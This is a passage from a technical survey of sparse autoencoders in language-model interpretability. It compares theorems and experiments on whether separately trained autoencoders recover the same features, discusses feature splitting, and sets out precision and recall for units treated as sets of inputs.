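The right side subtracts part of the parent's direction from the child's and raises the parent's amount to compensate. For $\lambda \geq 0$, the new parent amount is positive exactly when $z_i$ is, because $z_j$ is positive only when $z_i$ is. The child's amount may need rescaling to give its new direction length one, but it stays positive on the same inputs. In both versions, each feature fires on the same inputs, the reconstruction is exact, and L0 is the same.

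Let the parent's direction be $(1, 0)$ and the child's $(0, 1)$, and let an input contain 2 of the parent and 1 of the child:

| $\lambda$ | Parent's amount | Child's direction | Child's amount | Sum of amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 4.41 |
| 0 | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| −1 | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| −2 | 0 | (0.89, 0.45) | 2.24 | 2.24 |

A negative $\lambda$ moves part of the parent's direction into the child. At $\lambda = -2$, the parent's unit is inactive on an input that contains the parent, which is absorption. Theorem 3 rules out negative values by letting the child's amount exceed the parent's by any factor, so a negative $\lambda$ would make $z_i + \lambda z_j$ negative on some inputs. Positive values are still possible, so the set of inputs that contain a hierarchical atom is fixed but its direction is not. The direction matters for steering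 because adding $(0, 1)$ to $x$ adds only the child, while adding $(-0.71, 0.71)$ also removes some of the parent.

The last column of the table shows why the training objective also matters. The sum of the amounts is the L1 penalty, which falls as $\lambda$ becomes more negative. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) shows that in ideal dictionary learning with this penalty, an optimal unit never turns on only while another is active. On any finite dataset, a slightly negative $\lambda$ keeps all the amounts non-negative and lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the separate parent and child of Theorem 3 are not optimal under L1. The two results are consistent because Theorem 3 limits the number of active units but does not penalize their size. Dorrell also finds that a wide enough dictionary trained with L1 gives every ray of data its own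 unit, so widening it further would not lead to a fixed list of atoms.

### Two results from 2025

Peng and colleagues compare dictionaries but don't analyze how training finds them. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) do both in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, but they make stronger assumptions about the data.

Their identifiability theorem holds even when the number of atoms is unknown. Any list of components, whatever its length, that reproduces the same data and meets the same conditions must contain the original directions, up to a small error, or split them into groups whose members add up to the originals. The conditions are that each input contains a bounded number of atoms, that atoms are not too faint when present, that their directions are nearly perpendicular, and that they seldom occur together. When one atom is present, any other must be present far less than $1/\sqrt{N}$ of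 the time. For a million atoms, that means far less than one time in a thousand, which excludes parent and child atoms as well as ordinary associations such as tennis and Wimbledon. The regular distributions of Peng and colleagues allow one atom to accompany another 90% of the time.

The recovery theorem of Chen and colleagues applies to a training procedure in which each unit learns independently of the others and has a fixed negative bias that makes it fire on a small share $p$ of inputs. If the atoms' directions are random and all atoms are about equally common, then after a fixed number of steps every atom has at least one unit almost perfectly aligned with it. With $N$ atoms, $s$ of them active at a time in equal amounts, the SAE needs roughly $N(1/p)^s$ units, which is 384 million for 384 atoms, three active atoms and a $p$ of 1%. Far narrower SAEs succeed in simulations where the units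 influence one another. Once one unit has learned an atom, the remaining error no longer contains it, and the other units learn something else. The limit on co-occurrence seems to matter in practice, since recovery in a simulation with 256 atoms dropped sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 1/16.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about SAEs that use the same weights for encoding and decoding and have no biases or sparsity penalty. They assume that atoms occur independently and that any two directions are at least 90 degrees apart. They conclude that such SAEs recover the atoms fully only when atoms are so rare that almost no input contains two of them.

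One of their examples has atoms along $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ in the amounts 0.5, 1 and 0.8, which add up to the activation vector $(0.5, 0.2)$. An SAE with the correct three directions reconstructs this vector perfectly, but its unit activations are 0.5 for the first atom, 0.2 for the second and 0 for the third. No method could determine the true amounts from this vector alone, because the amounts 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same vector. The example doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues, because its opposite directions violate the isometry condition.

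The theorems behind the general conclusion are less certain. Cui and colleagues state that for atoms arranged in polygons, the atoms' own directions are always an optimal set of weights. This fails for three directions 120 degrees apart, with each atom present half the time in the amount 1, because making all the weights 10% longer lowers the average squared error from 0.094 to 0.075. They also state that the correct solution is unique in the limit of extreme sparsity if the SAE has exactly $N$ units. A counterexample is four atoms along $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy model. Rotating all four of the SAE's directions by 45 degrees leaves every reconstruction perfect, but each atom now activates two units. An L1 penalty would rule out the rotated solution, because the two unit activations sum to 1.41 instead of 1. So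 rare atoms are not enough for an SAE to find the right directions, and training also has to favor sparse codes.

Simulations by Cui and colleagues, with 200 atoms in 20 dimensions, support the weaker claim that the average number of atoms that activate a unit falls as the atoms become rarer.

### The assumptions in real models

The postulate requires $x$ to equal a sparse sum of atoms exactly. Theorem 2 allows the SAE to make errors but keeps this assumption. Real SAEs leave part of $x$ unexplained, up to 35% of the variance for Templeton and colleagues. This remainder could consist of rare atoms, as the theory predicts, or of structure that isn't a sparse sum, and the size of the error doesn't distinguish the two. The error also weakens uniqueness. If two codes both reconstruct $x$ to within a distance $\varepsilon$, the isometry condition guarantees only that they differ by at most $2\varepsilon/\gamma$.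 When 35% of the variance is missing, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.59 times the typical length of a centred activation vector. With $\gamma = 0.45$, the two codes could then differ by 2.6 times that length, so the bound barely constrains them.

A finite set of texts can't be $K$-rich for $K$ above 1, because any finite set of points lies on finitely many lines. Even with unlimited text, some combinations of atoms would be missing. For example, a token can't be in both Arabic and Cyrillic script, so if each script is an atom, no input contains both and Theorem 1 doesn't apply.

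The isometry condition is practically impossible to check in full. For the widest SAEs of Peng and colleagues, with 131,072 units and $k = 128$, it covers about $10^{803}$ sets of 256 directions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a weaker condition that covers only the sets formed by combining the active units of two codes that occur in the data. They prove that this condition makes the codes for that data nearly unique if the units occur together in varied enough combinations, and report that the dictionaries they trained approximately satisfy it. They also prove that without some such condition the directions don't always determine the codes, because for some dictionaries every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different units on some inputs.

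Nobody knows $K$ for a real model either, and texts probably don't all contain the same number of atoms. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, where the true number was eight, SAEs tolerated some error in $k$. When $k$ was far too small, units in SAEs of different widths often still had matching directions but no longer fired on the same inputs. For the real embedding models, they raised $k$ from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew wider. They acknowledge that researchers need a way to tell when $k$ is right.

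The assumption of near-optimal training is just as hard to verify, because finding the best sparse code is computationally intractable in general, even for a known dictionary. Theorem 2 compares the SAE with dictionaries that may use any rule to assign codes, but an SAE must use its encoder, and Nelson and colleagues doubt that the encoder is powerful enough to find the best codes. There is some indirect evidence that training gets close to an optimum. Dorrell derived conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under the L1 penalty, and found that real SAEs meet them on their training data but increasingly fail on datasets that differ more from it. Even a local optimum must meet these conditions, so an SAE can meet them and still be far from the best possible dictionary.

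Since the assumptions are hard to check directly, Peng and colleagues test the theory's predictions. If common atoms exist and SAEs recover them, SAEs that have different widths or were trained on different texts should share many directions.

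## Whether separately trained autoencoders find the same features

Researchers have trained SAEs with different seeds (which fix the random starting weights), widths, or training texts to test whether the same units reappear. The recovery theorem covers only the most common atoms, so the results have to show which units reappear as well as how many.

### How to measure agreement

The units of an SAE have no natural order, so unit 100 of one SAE has no special connection to unit 100 of another. Before comparing two SAEs, researchers have to pair their units, which takes a similarity score, a pairing rule and a threshold.

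The usual score is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert_2\, \lVert d'_j \rVert_2}$$

The main alternative to cosine similarity is the correlation between the unit activations $f_i(x)$ and $f'_j(x)$ over a collection of texts, where the prime marks the second SAE. Unlike cosine similarity, correlation captures when the units fire, but it requires texts and its value depends on which ones are used.

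The simplest pairing rule matches each unit with its nearest neighbor in the other SAE, so several units can share a partner. A one-to-one rule uses each partner at most once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A stricter, exclusive rule counts a pair only if neither unit has a second partner above the similarity threshold.

The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Suppose one SAE has the decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and another has (0.8, 0.6), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). The first SAE's directions have cosine similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96 with (0.8, 0.6), and none above zero with the other two. The number of its units that find a partner is then:

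| Threshold | Nearest neighbor | One-to-one | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Some measures, such as the one in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), ignore the sign of the cosine. All three units would then have one-to-one partners at 0.7, because (0, 1) would match (0, −1). This is a questionable way to compare SAEs because unit activations can't be negative, so these two units can only push $x$ in opposite directions.

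In trained SAEs, the rule for pairing units matters little. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found essentially the same share of matching units whether they paired units by nearest neighbor or with the Hungarian algorithm. The threshold for counting a pair as a match matters more. When Peng and colleagues compared SAEs of width 131,072 for two different embedding models, about 11,000 units had partners at a correlation threshold of 0.7 and about 27,000 at 0.5.

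The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, for both cosines and correlations. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never come that close by chance. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other, and found that no pair reached 0.7.

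### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 units, on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the units of the two SAEs twice, once by encoder vector and once by decoder direction. They called a unit shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, 42% of the units were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 units on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

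Training more SAEs only slightly reduced the share of units without a match. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's units still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as a unit for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable units that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activation vectors but not a complete list of what the model uses.

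Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, treated a unit's reappearance in other SAEs as a probability rather than a yes-or-no question. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 units each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each unit of a chosen SAE. On average, a unit had a match in about 75% of them. They called a unit stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They found that 52% of units were stable and 10% unstable. The share of units that match is therefore about three quarters or about half, depending on whether a unit has to reappear in one randomly chosen other run or in nearly all of them.

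The type of SAE also makes a difference:

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable units | Unstable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The most stable SAE has the worst reconstructions, and raising $k$ improves the reconstructions of TopK SAEs but makes them less stable. Lim and colleagues found a much sharper drop in stability on Pythia 70M. Among SAEs with 8,192 units, about 64% of units reappeared under two other seeds at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but only about 3% did at $k = 256$. Most units in the $k = 256$ SAE hardly ever fired. About 16% of those that fired regularly were stable, so the share of stable units also depends on whether inactive units count.

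Longer training increases agreement between autoencoders but doesn't make it complete. In Gerasimov and colleagues' setup, the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They found an average similarity of 0.80 between paired decoder directions for TopK SAEs with 16,384 units on Pythia 160M. This doesn't contradict the 42% of Paulo and Belrose, which is a share of features rather than an average similarity. The 0.80 was also calculated without the encoder vectors, and with the settings that gave the highest agreement.

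Their results on architecture differ from those of the other studies. In their experiments, TopK was among the most consistent types, and the plain ReLU SAE was less consistent. They attribute the ReLU SAE's low score to its many rarely active units, which contribute almost nothing to the average. The ranking therefore probably depends on how well each SAE was tuned, and it is not yet safe to generalize that ReLU SAEs are more stable.

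### Same direction, different effect

Two units with matching decoder directions may still fire on different inputs, so Lim and colleagues also compared the activations of their stable units. Matched units had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a median of at most 0.03, so these matches were not just nearby directions.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) used a stricter test on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated a unit, recorded how the model's output changed, and did the same with the unit's match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among the trained units.

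Part of this can be predicted without running the rest of the model. At the layer where the SAEs operate, and with decoder directions of length one, the relative squared difference between the contributions of units $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{\sum_x \lVert f'_j(x)\, d'_j - f_i(x)\, d_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum_x f_i(x)^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists of unit activations, and $r$ is the ratio of their lengths. Li predicted a pass when this number was at most 0.25, and the prediction was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images.

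The formula shows that the usual threshold for counting two units as the same, a similarity of 0.7 between their directions, is weak. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the difference is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - c^2\rho^2$. At a similarity of 0.7, the difference is at least 0.51 even when the units fire in perfect proportion. Reducing it to 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. Two units that meet the usual threshold may therefore be poor substitutes for each other in an intervention.

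### Feature splitting

Some units seem to divide in a wider SAE, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 units had one unit that fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 units had three. One fired more on letters, another fired more on digits, and the third fired on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 units had many more base64 units. A unit in a wider SAE can also combine parts of several units from a narrower one, so the splits don't form a neat tree.

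Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. On this view, a narrow SAE has too few units to separate the true features in a cluster, so it summarizes each cluster with one broad unit.

But a sparsity penalty could also produce fine distinctions that aren't in the model. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE with six units can have one unit for each color and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with nine units can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The second SAE reconstructs the input equally well with half the L0, but its "blue square" unit combines two components that the model represents separately.

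In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE units could be the basic parts of a model. They called a set of units canonical if it was unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304.

In one test of completeness, researchers inserted single units from a wider SAE into a narrower one. If the reconstruction improved, the unit contributed something that the narrower SAE lacked. If it got worse, the narrower SAE already represented that content, and the combined SAE counted it twice. Units whose decoder direction had no match above 0.7 in the narrower SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 units in the second-narrowest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the narrowest. One of them fires on the phrase "make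 sure", and the narrowest SAE reconstructs activation vectors distinctly worse where that unit is active.

This shows that narrow SAEs are incomplete, but it isn't evidence against atoms, because an SAE with fewer units than there are atoms has to leave some out.

Leask and colleagues tested whether an SAE's units are atomic, meaning that they can't be broken down into smaller parts, and their results suggest that some aren't. They trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It broke down the direction of a unit for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with "E". As a check, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of one unit's parts and asked it to pick that unit's description from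 five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The parts also resembled the units of an ordinary SAE about as wide as the meta-SAE. So the directions in a wide SAE seem to contain directions that a narrower SAE finds by itself.

It is less clear whether the Einstein unit is therefore a compound. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, and the remainder could include whatever is specific to Einstein. Directions can also overlap for reasons other than composition. Bricken and colleagues suggest that separate components will have similar directions if they have similar effects on the model's output.

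The average L0 of Leask and colleagues' SAEs stayed between 35 and 44 while the width grew 128-fold. If their wide SAEs had too few active units for the number of atoms in each input, they would have had to merge atoms, as in the blue square example, and the result might not apply to SAEs in general.

### Two embedding models and nine widths

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues tested this possibility along with their theory's other predictions. They trained TopK SAEs on the vectors that two embedding models, from Google and Nvidia, produced for about 90 million texts. The SAEs' widths ranged from 512 to 131,072, doubling at each step, and $k$ rose with width from 32 to 128.

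The first prediction is that many units of a narrow SAE should reappear in every wider one. With one-to-one matching at a cosine of 0.7, 72.6% of the directions at width 4,096 had a match in all five wider SAEs for Google's model, and 69.4% did for Nvidia's. Matching by unit activations gave 59.7% and 66.4%, respectively.

Peng and colleagues also repeated parts of the experiment with another seed and with a fixed $k$. For Google's model the shares were:

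| Width and $k$ | Match in an SAE of the same width with another seed | Match in every wider SAE | Match in every wider SAE after retraining with $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512, $k = 32$ | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096, $k = 32$ | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768, $k = 64$ | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

The rows are not quite comparable, since the narrowest SAE has to match eight wider ones and the widest only two. Still, the number of persistent units grows from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as expected if wider SAEs recover a longer list of atoms. At width 32,768, changing the width loses few matches beyond those already lost by changing the seed.

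The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts share units. Peng and colleagues used five sets of training texts: their full collection of datasets, the datasets built from Wikipedia, the remaining datasets, and two groups made by splitting the collection at random. Between 26% and 59% of the units at width 16,384 had partners in an SAE trained on another set. For comparison, at most 15% of the sets' principal components matched, and the median was 1%.

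This shows that similar data alone doesn't explain the agreement, but the comparison with principal components makes the agreement look stronger than it is. Principal components are a weak baseline because a small change in the data can rotate components that have similar variances. Some of the training sets also overlap. The full collection contains the other four, and the Wikipedia set is so large that it must share texts with both random groups.

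The theory's third prediction is that a wide enough SAE should have units for both a parent category and its children, even though splitting seems to destroy broad units as the width grows. Peng and colleagues looked for single units that identify categories such as a word's first letter, a city's continent or a species' family. At every level of the hierarchies, recovery was best on average at one of the two largest widths.

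In a few cases a parent unit disappeared and then came back. The best unit for words beginning with "a" fired on the following shares of words with four two-letter beginnings:

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate units covered most of the missing "ab", "ap" and "as" words. Peng and colleagues explain this with an analogy to molecules. With one unit for a parent feature and its two children, an SAE learns a blend of all three. With two units, it learns one blend for each child, each including the parent, so no unit fires on the whole family. With three, it can separate the parent from the children.

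The decoder direction hardly changed in the meantime. At width 2,048, the "a" unit had stopped firing on most "ab" words, but its direction still consisted mostly of the direction that the widest SAE uses for "a". In a comparison of decoder directions, the unit would have appeared to persist.

However, the disappearance and return no longer occurred when Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs the same $k$ of 128 as the widest ones, so width alone doesn't explain them. They infer that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active units. That fits their theory, which assumes a suitable $k$, and supports the suspicion about Leask and colleagues' wide SAEs. Because $k$ increased along with width, the U-shaped pattern isn't evidence that greater width brings lost parents back.

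### Whether the two sets of results conflict

The two studies' match rates differ less than their conclusions do. At width 32,768, Peng and colleagues found that 54.5% of units had a match in an autoencoder trained with another seed. Paulo and Belrose found 42% at the same width, using a stricter rule that also compares encoder vectors. The studies also used different models. Paulo and Belrose used one activation vector per token from an MLP, while Peng and colleagues used one vector per text from the end of an embedding model. Peng and colleagues call testing residual streams a natural next step.

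The two papers also make different claims. Paulo and Belrose deny that an SAE yields a complete and universal list of features. Peng and colleagues predict that many units recur, which is compatible with many others not recurring. This makes their prediction hard to refute, because they don't specify how many units should recur and the constant in their theorem is far too large to give a useful number.

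A sharper test of the theorem is whether the units that recur are the common ones. Song and colleagues found that the paired directions of their rarest units had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. In Peng and colleagues' SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 units, a randomly chosen persistent unit was more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80% to 92% of comparisons. Lim and colleagues got only 61% on the same measure, where chance would give 50%. Paulo and Belrose also found many units that fired often but had no counterpart.

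Some of this gap may come from different definitions of prevalence. Peng and colleagues counted only firings stronger than the SAE's median positive activation, so their measure combines how often a unit fires with how strongly. Lim and colleagues counted every firing, and their figure rose from 61% to 78% when they used the average strength of a unit's firings instead. But the theorem is about how often an atom is present, so its main prediction has only weak support for the SAEs on Pythia.

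Lim and colleagues found that units whose decoder directions have close neighbors in the same SAE are more likely to recur under another seed. This was their best single predictor, and it alone gave 82%. They had expected the opposite, because they thought a crowded region would leave more freedom to choose different directions. The finding is also a problem for the molecular account, which treats clusters of similar directions as a sign of blends. If that account is right, blends can be highly reproducible.

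Peng and colleagues' own figures support the same conclusion. At width 512, 92% of units had a match in an SAE trained with another seed, but only 59% had a match in every wider SAE. About a third of the units therefore reappear when training is repeated but are missing from at least one wider SAE. If the atomic theory is right, these units are blends of atoms that training produces consistently, so agreement between seeds doesn't show that a unit is an atom.

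### Unstable units in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the decoder directions of units that don't recur across seeds cluster in a smaller part of the space than those of units that do. This part is similar from seed to seed, so different SAEs seem to divide up the same region in different ways.

The effect also appeared in an artificial dataset with 100 known components in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions spread over the whole space, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight components, each with a coefficient of 1. SAEs trained with different seeds almost always found the eighty. The other twenty had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the SAEs partly recovered the plane containing them.

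The theory of atoms explains why autoencoders trained with different seeds can find different features. Twenty directions in one plane violate the isometry condition, so several codes fit equally well and each autoencoder can learn a different one. Curves such as the circle formed by the days of the week could cause the same problem in a language model.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the evidence from the artificial example. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable directions take up 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Any two regions that large will overlap a good deal. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't show that every unstable unit arises this way.

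The unstable units also matter less to the reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable units, but removing four times as many of them to compensate still did far less damage than removing stable units. Automatically written labels mention substrings for 39% of unstable units and 11% of stable ones.

Drawing on this case, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers generally treat the choice of unit, subspace or circuit as a hypothesis, and look for what stays the same across seeds and other conditions. If a subspace recurs but its units don't, a claim about the model is safer when it refers to the subspace.

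### Consistency as a reporting standard

Song and colleagues want researchers to report agreement between runs routinely, alongside reconstruction error and L0. For two SAEs of width $m$ they propose the average

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m} \max_{\tau} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|d_i \cdot d'_{\tau(i)}|}{\lVert d_i \rVert_2\, \lVert d'_{\tau(i)} \rVert_2}$$

where $\tau$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The name stands for pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. They recommend breaking the result down by how often units fire, since the average hides large differences between common and rare ones.

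They anticipate the objection that a useful decomposition needn't be unique. They answer that single runs are fine for exploration, but claims about causes or safety need units that other researchers can find again. Recurring units also have a practical benefit, because labeling thousands of units takes a lot of work, which has to be redone for each new SAE if the units don't recur.

The measure works as intended in simulations where the number of units equals the number of true components. When there are more units than components, it can underestimate how well the SAEs recover the true components. With 160 units and 80 components, the SAEs' average similarity was 0.95 to the true directions but only 0.77 to one another. Several units approximated the same component well, and the redundant units differed between runs.

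Comparing separately trained autoencoders can also give too optimistic a result. Principal components computed twice from the same data agree perfectly, apart from ties and arbitrary signs, whether or not the model uses them. Shared starting weights can also raise agreement. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind initialized every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection with the same seed, which may partly explain a match between two of them. Lim and colleagues warn that training every SAE on the data in the same order probably makes their units easier to match.

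## A feature as a set of inputs

When the "a" unit of Peng and colleagues stopped firing on most "ab" words, its decoder direction hardly changed. Researchers who care mainly about which inputs a unit picks out can define it by its firing set instead:

$$R_i = \{x \in X : f_i(x) > 0\}$$

Here $X$ is the set of activation vectors under study. A concept $C$ is the set of those vectors whose inputs have some property, such as being in Arabic script. "Unit $i$ represents $C$" means that $R_i$ and $C$ have nearly the same members. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026) develop this view in detail in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They argue that researchers already interpret units by looking at the examples that activate them, so a unit should be treated as a set of examples. The definition needs no hypothetical atoms, but somebody has to decide which inputs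 have the concept.

### Precision and recall

Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 inputs contain the concept. A unit fires on 800 of the inputs, and 700 of those contain the concept.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Unit is silent | 300 | 98,900 | 99,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of the unit's firings that have the concept, and recall is the share of the concept on which the unit fires. F1 combines them:

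$$\text{precision} = \frac{700}{800} = 0.875, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{700}{1000} = 0.70, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 700}{800 + 1000} \approx 0.78$$

A July 2024 Anthropic note uses "specificity" for precision and "sensitivity" for recall. Statisticians also use "sensitivity" for recall, but they define "specificity" as the share of inputs without the concept on which the unit does not fire, which here is 98,900 out of 99,000, or 0.999. For a rare concept, statistical specificity is high for almost any unit that seldom fires. A unit that fired on 800 inputs, none of them with the concept, would have a precision of zero and a statistical specificity of 0.992. The 98% specificity given for the Arabic-script unit at high activations was its precision.

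Precision also depends on how common the concept is among the test inputs. If the researcher tests the same unit on 1,000 inputs with the concept and 1,000 without it, the unit should fire on about 700 inputs with the concept and one without it. Its precision rises from 0.875 to 0.999.

All three numbers change again if a unit counts as firing only when $f_i(x)$ exceeds some threshold $t$ above zero. Suppose that most of the unit's false alarms are weak:

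| Threshold | Firings | With the concept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 700 | 0.875 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 700 | 665 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 400 | 396 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Recall cannot increase as the threshold rises. Precision usually rises, as it did for the Arabic-script unit, but it doesn't have to. At a threshold of 3, the unit misses 60% of the concept, which a report of precision alone would leave out.

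Recall is harder to measure because it requires finding text that contains the concept but does not make the unit fire. Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for relevance to four concepts, which the company had earlier matched with units of its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them, the Golden Gate Bridge, came up too rarely to test. For the other three, the matching unit did not fire anywhere in most of the relevant passages. For example, the brain-science unit did not fire on a passage about nerve fiber growth, and the unit for tourist attractions did not fire on one about Angkor Wat.

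Other units in the same SAEs had higher recall, but most fitted the concept less well. The unit that fired on the most brain-science passages seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people. Tourist attractions were the only concept for which a single unit fired on every passage rated 9 or 10, and that unit responds to the history of such places. The note suggests that several units may together cover a broad topic, but its researchers could not account for all the clear instances this way.

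### Half-spaces and patches

The firing set of a ReLU unit is the half-space that Hindupur and colleagues described. A TopK unit fires on only part of its half-space, because its pre-activation must also be among the $k$ largest. In the earlier two-dimensional example with $k = 1$, unit 3 has a positive pre-activation over 180 degrees of the plane, but its pre-activation is the largest of the three only within a 45-degree wedge.

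With a larger $k$, the region where a unit fires can be non-convex. Suppose $k = 2$ and there are five units, four with pre-activations $1 + x_1$, $1 - x_1$, $1 + x_2$ and $1 - x_2$, and a fifth whose pre-activation is always 2. The fifth unit is inactive only when two others exceed 2, which happens when both coordinates have absolute values greater than 1. It therefore fires on a region shaped like a plus sign, which includes $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ but not their midpoint, $(1.5, 1.5)$.

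Competition between units can improve or worsen a unit's match with a concept. Zhang and colleagues compare a unit's TopK region with the region it would have without competition. Competition removes points from that region, which adds a miss for each removed point that belongs to the concept and eliminates a false alarm for each one that doesn't.

### Three grades of learning

Zhang and colleagues allow a group of units $M$ to represent a concept together. The group's region is the set of inputs on which all of its units fire:

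$$R_M = \bigcap_{i \in M} R_i$$

They call such a group a "unit" and its members "neurons". They distinguish three grades of learning. In *detection*, the group's region covers the concept, so recall is 1. In *separation*, the region also contains no other observed data, so precision is 1 too. In *approximation*, the region matches the concept across the whole space, including where there are no data.

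Detection is a weak condition, because a unit that always fires detects every concept. A group with no members does too, since its region is all of $X$ by convention. Ronge and colleagues found a unit labeled as being about climate change that was active on more than 96% of tokens, and it would come close to detecting every concept.

The printed definition of separation contains an error. It requires the units outside the group to be silent on every input outside $C$, but places no restriction on the units in the group. An SAE whose only unit always fires would then separate every concept. The proofs instead require that, on every input outside $C$, at least one unit in the group is silent. The definition of approximation repeats this error and also wrongly refers to points in $\mathbb{R}^d$. The activation vectors lie in $\mathbb{R}^n$, and $d$ is the width of the SAE. These errors don't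 affect the theorems, because the proofs use the correct versions of both definitions.

Approximation has a further difficulty for language models. If no text produces a given activation vector, nothing determines whether the concept is present there, so whether a response to that vector counts as a false alarm depends on how the researcher chose to extend the concept. Zhang and colleagues want the stricter grade because a unit might otherwise respond to new kinds of input unrelated to the concept.

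### Which concepts fit

Whether ReLU units can separate a concept $C$ from the rest of the data, $N$, depends on the convex hull of $C$, the smallest convex set that contains it. One unit can separate them exactly when the hull of $C$ does not meet the hull of $N$ or that hull's boundary. A group of units can separate them exactly when the hull of $C$ does not meet $N$ or the boundary of $N$.

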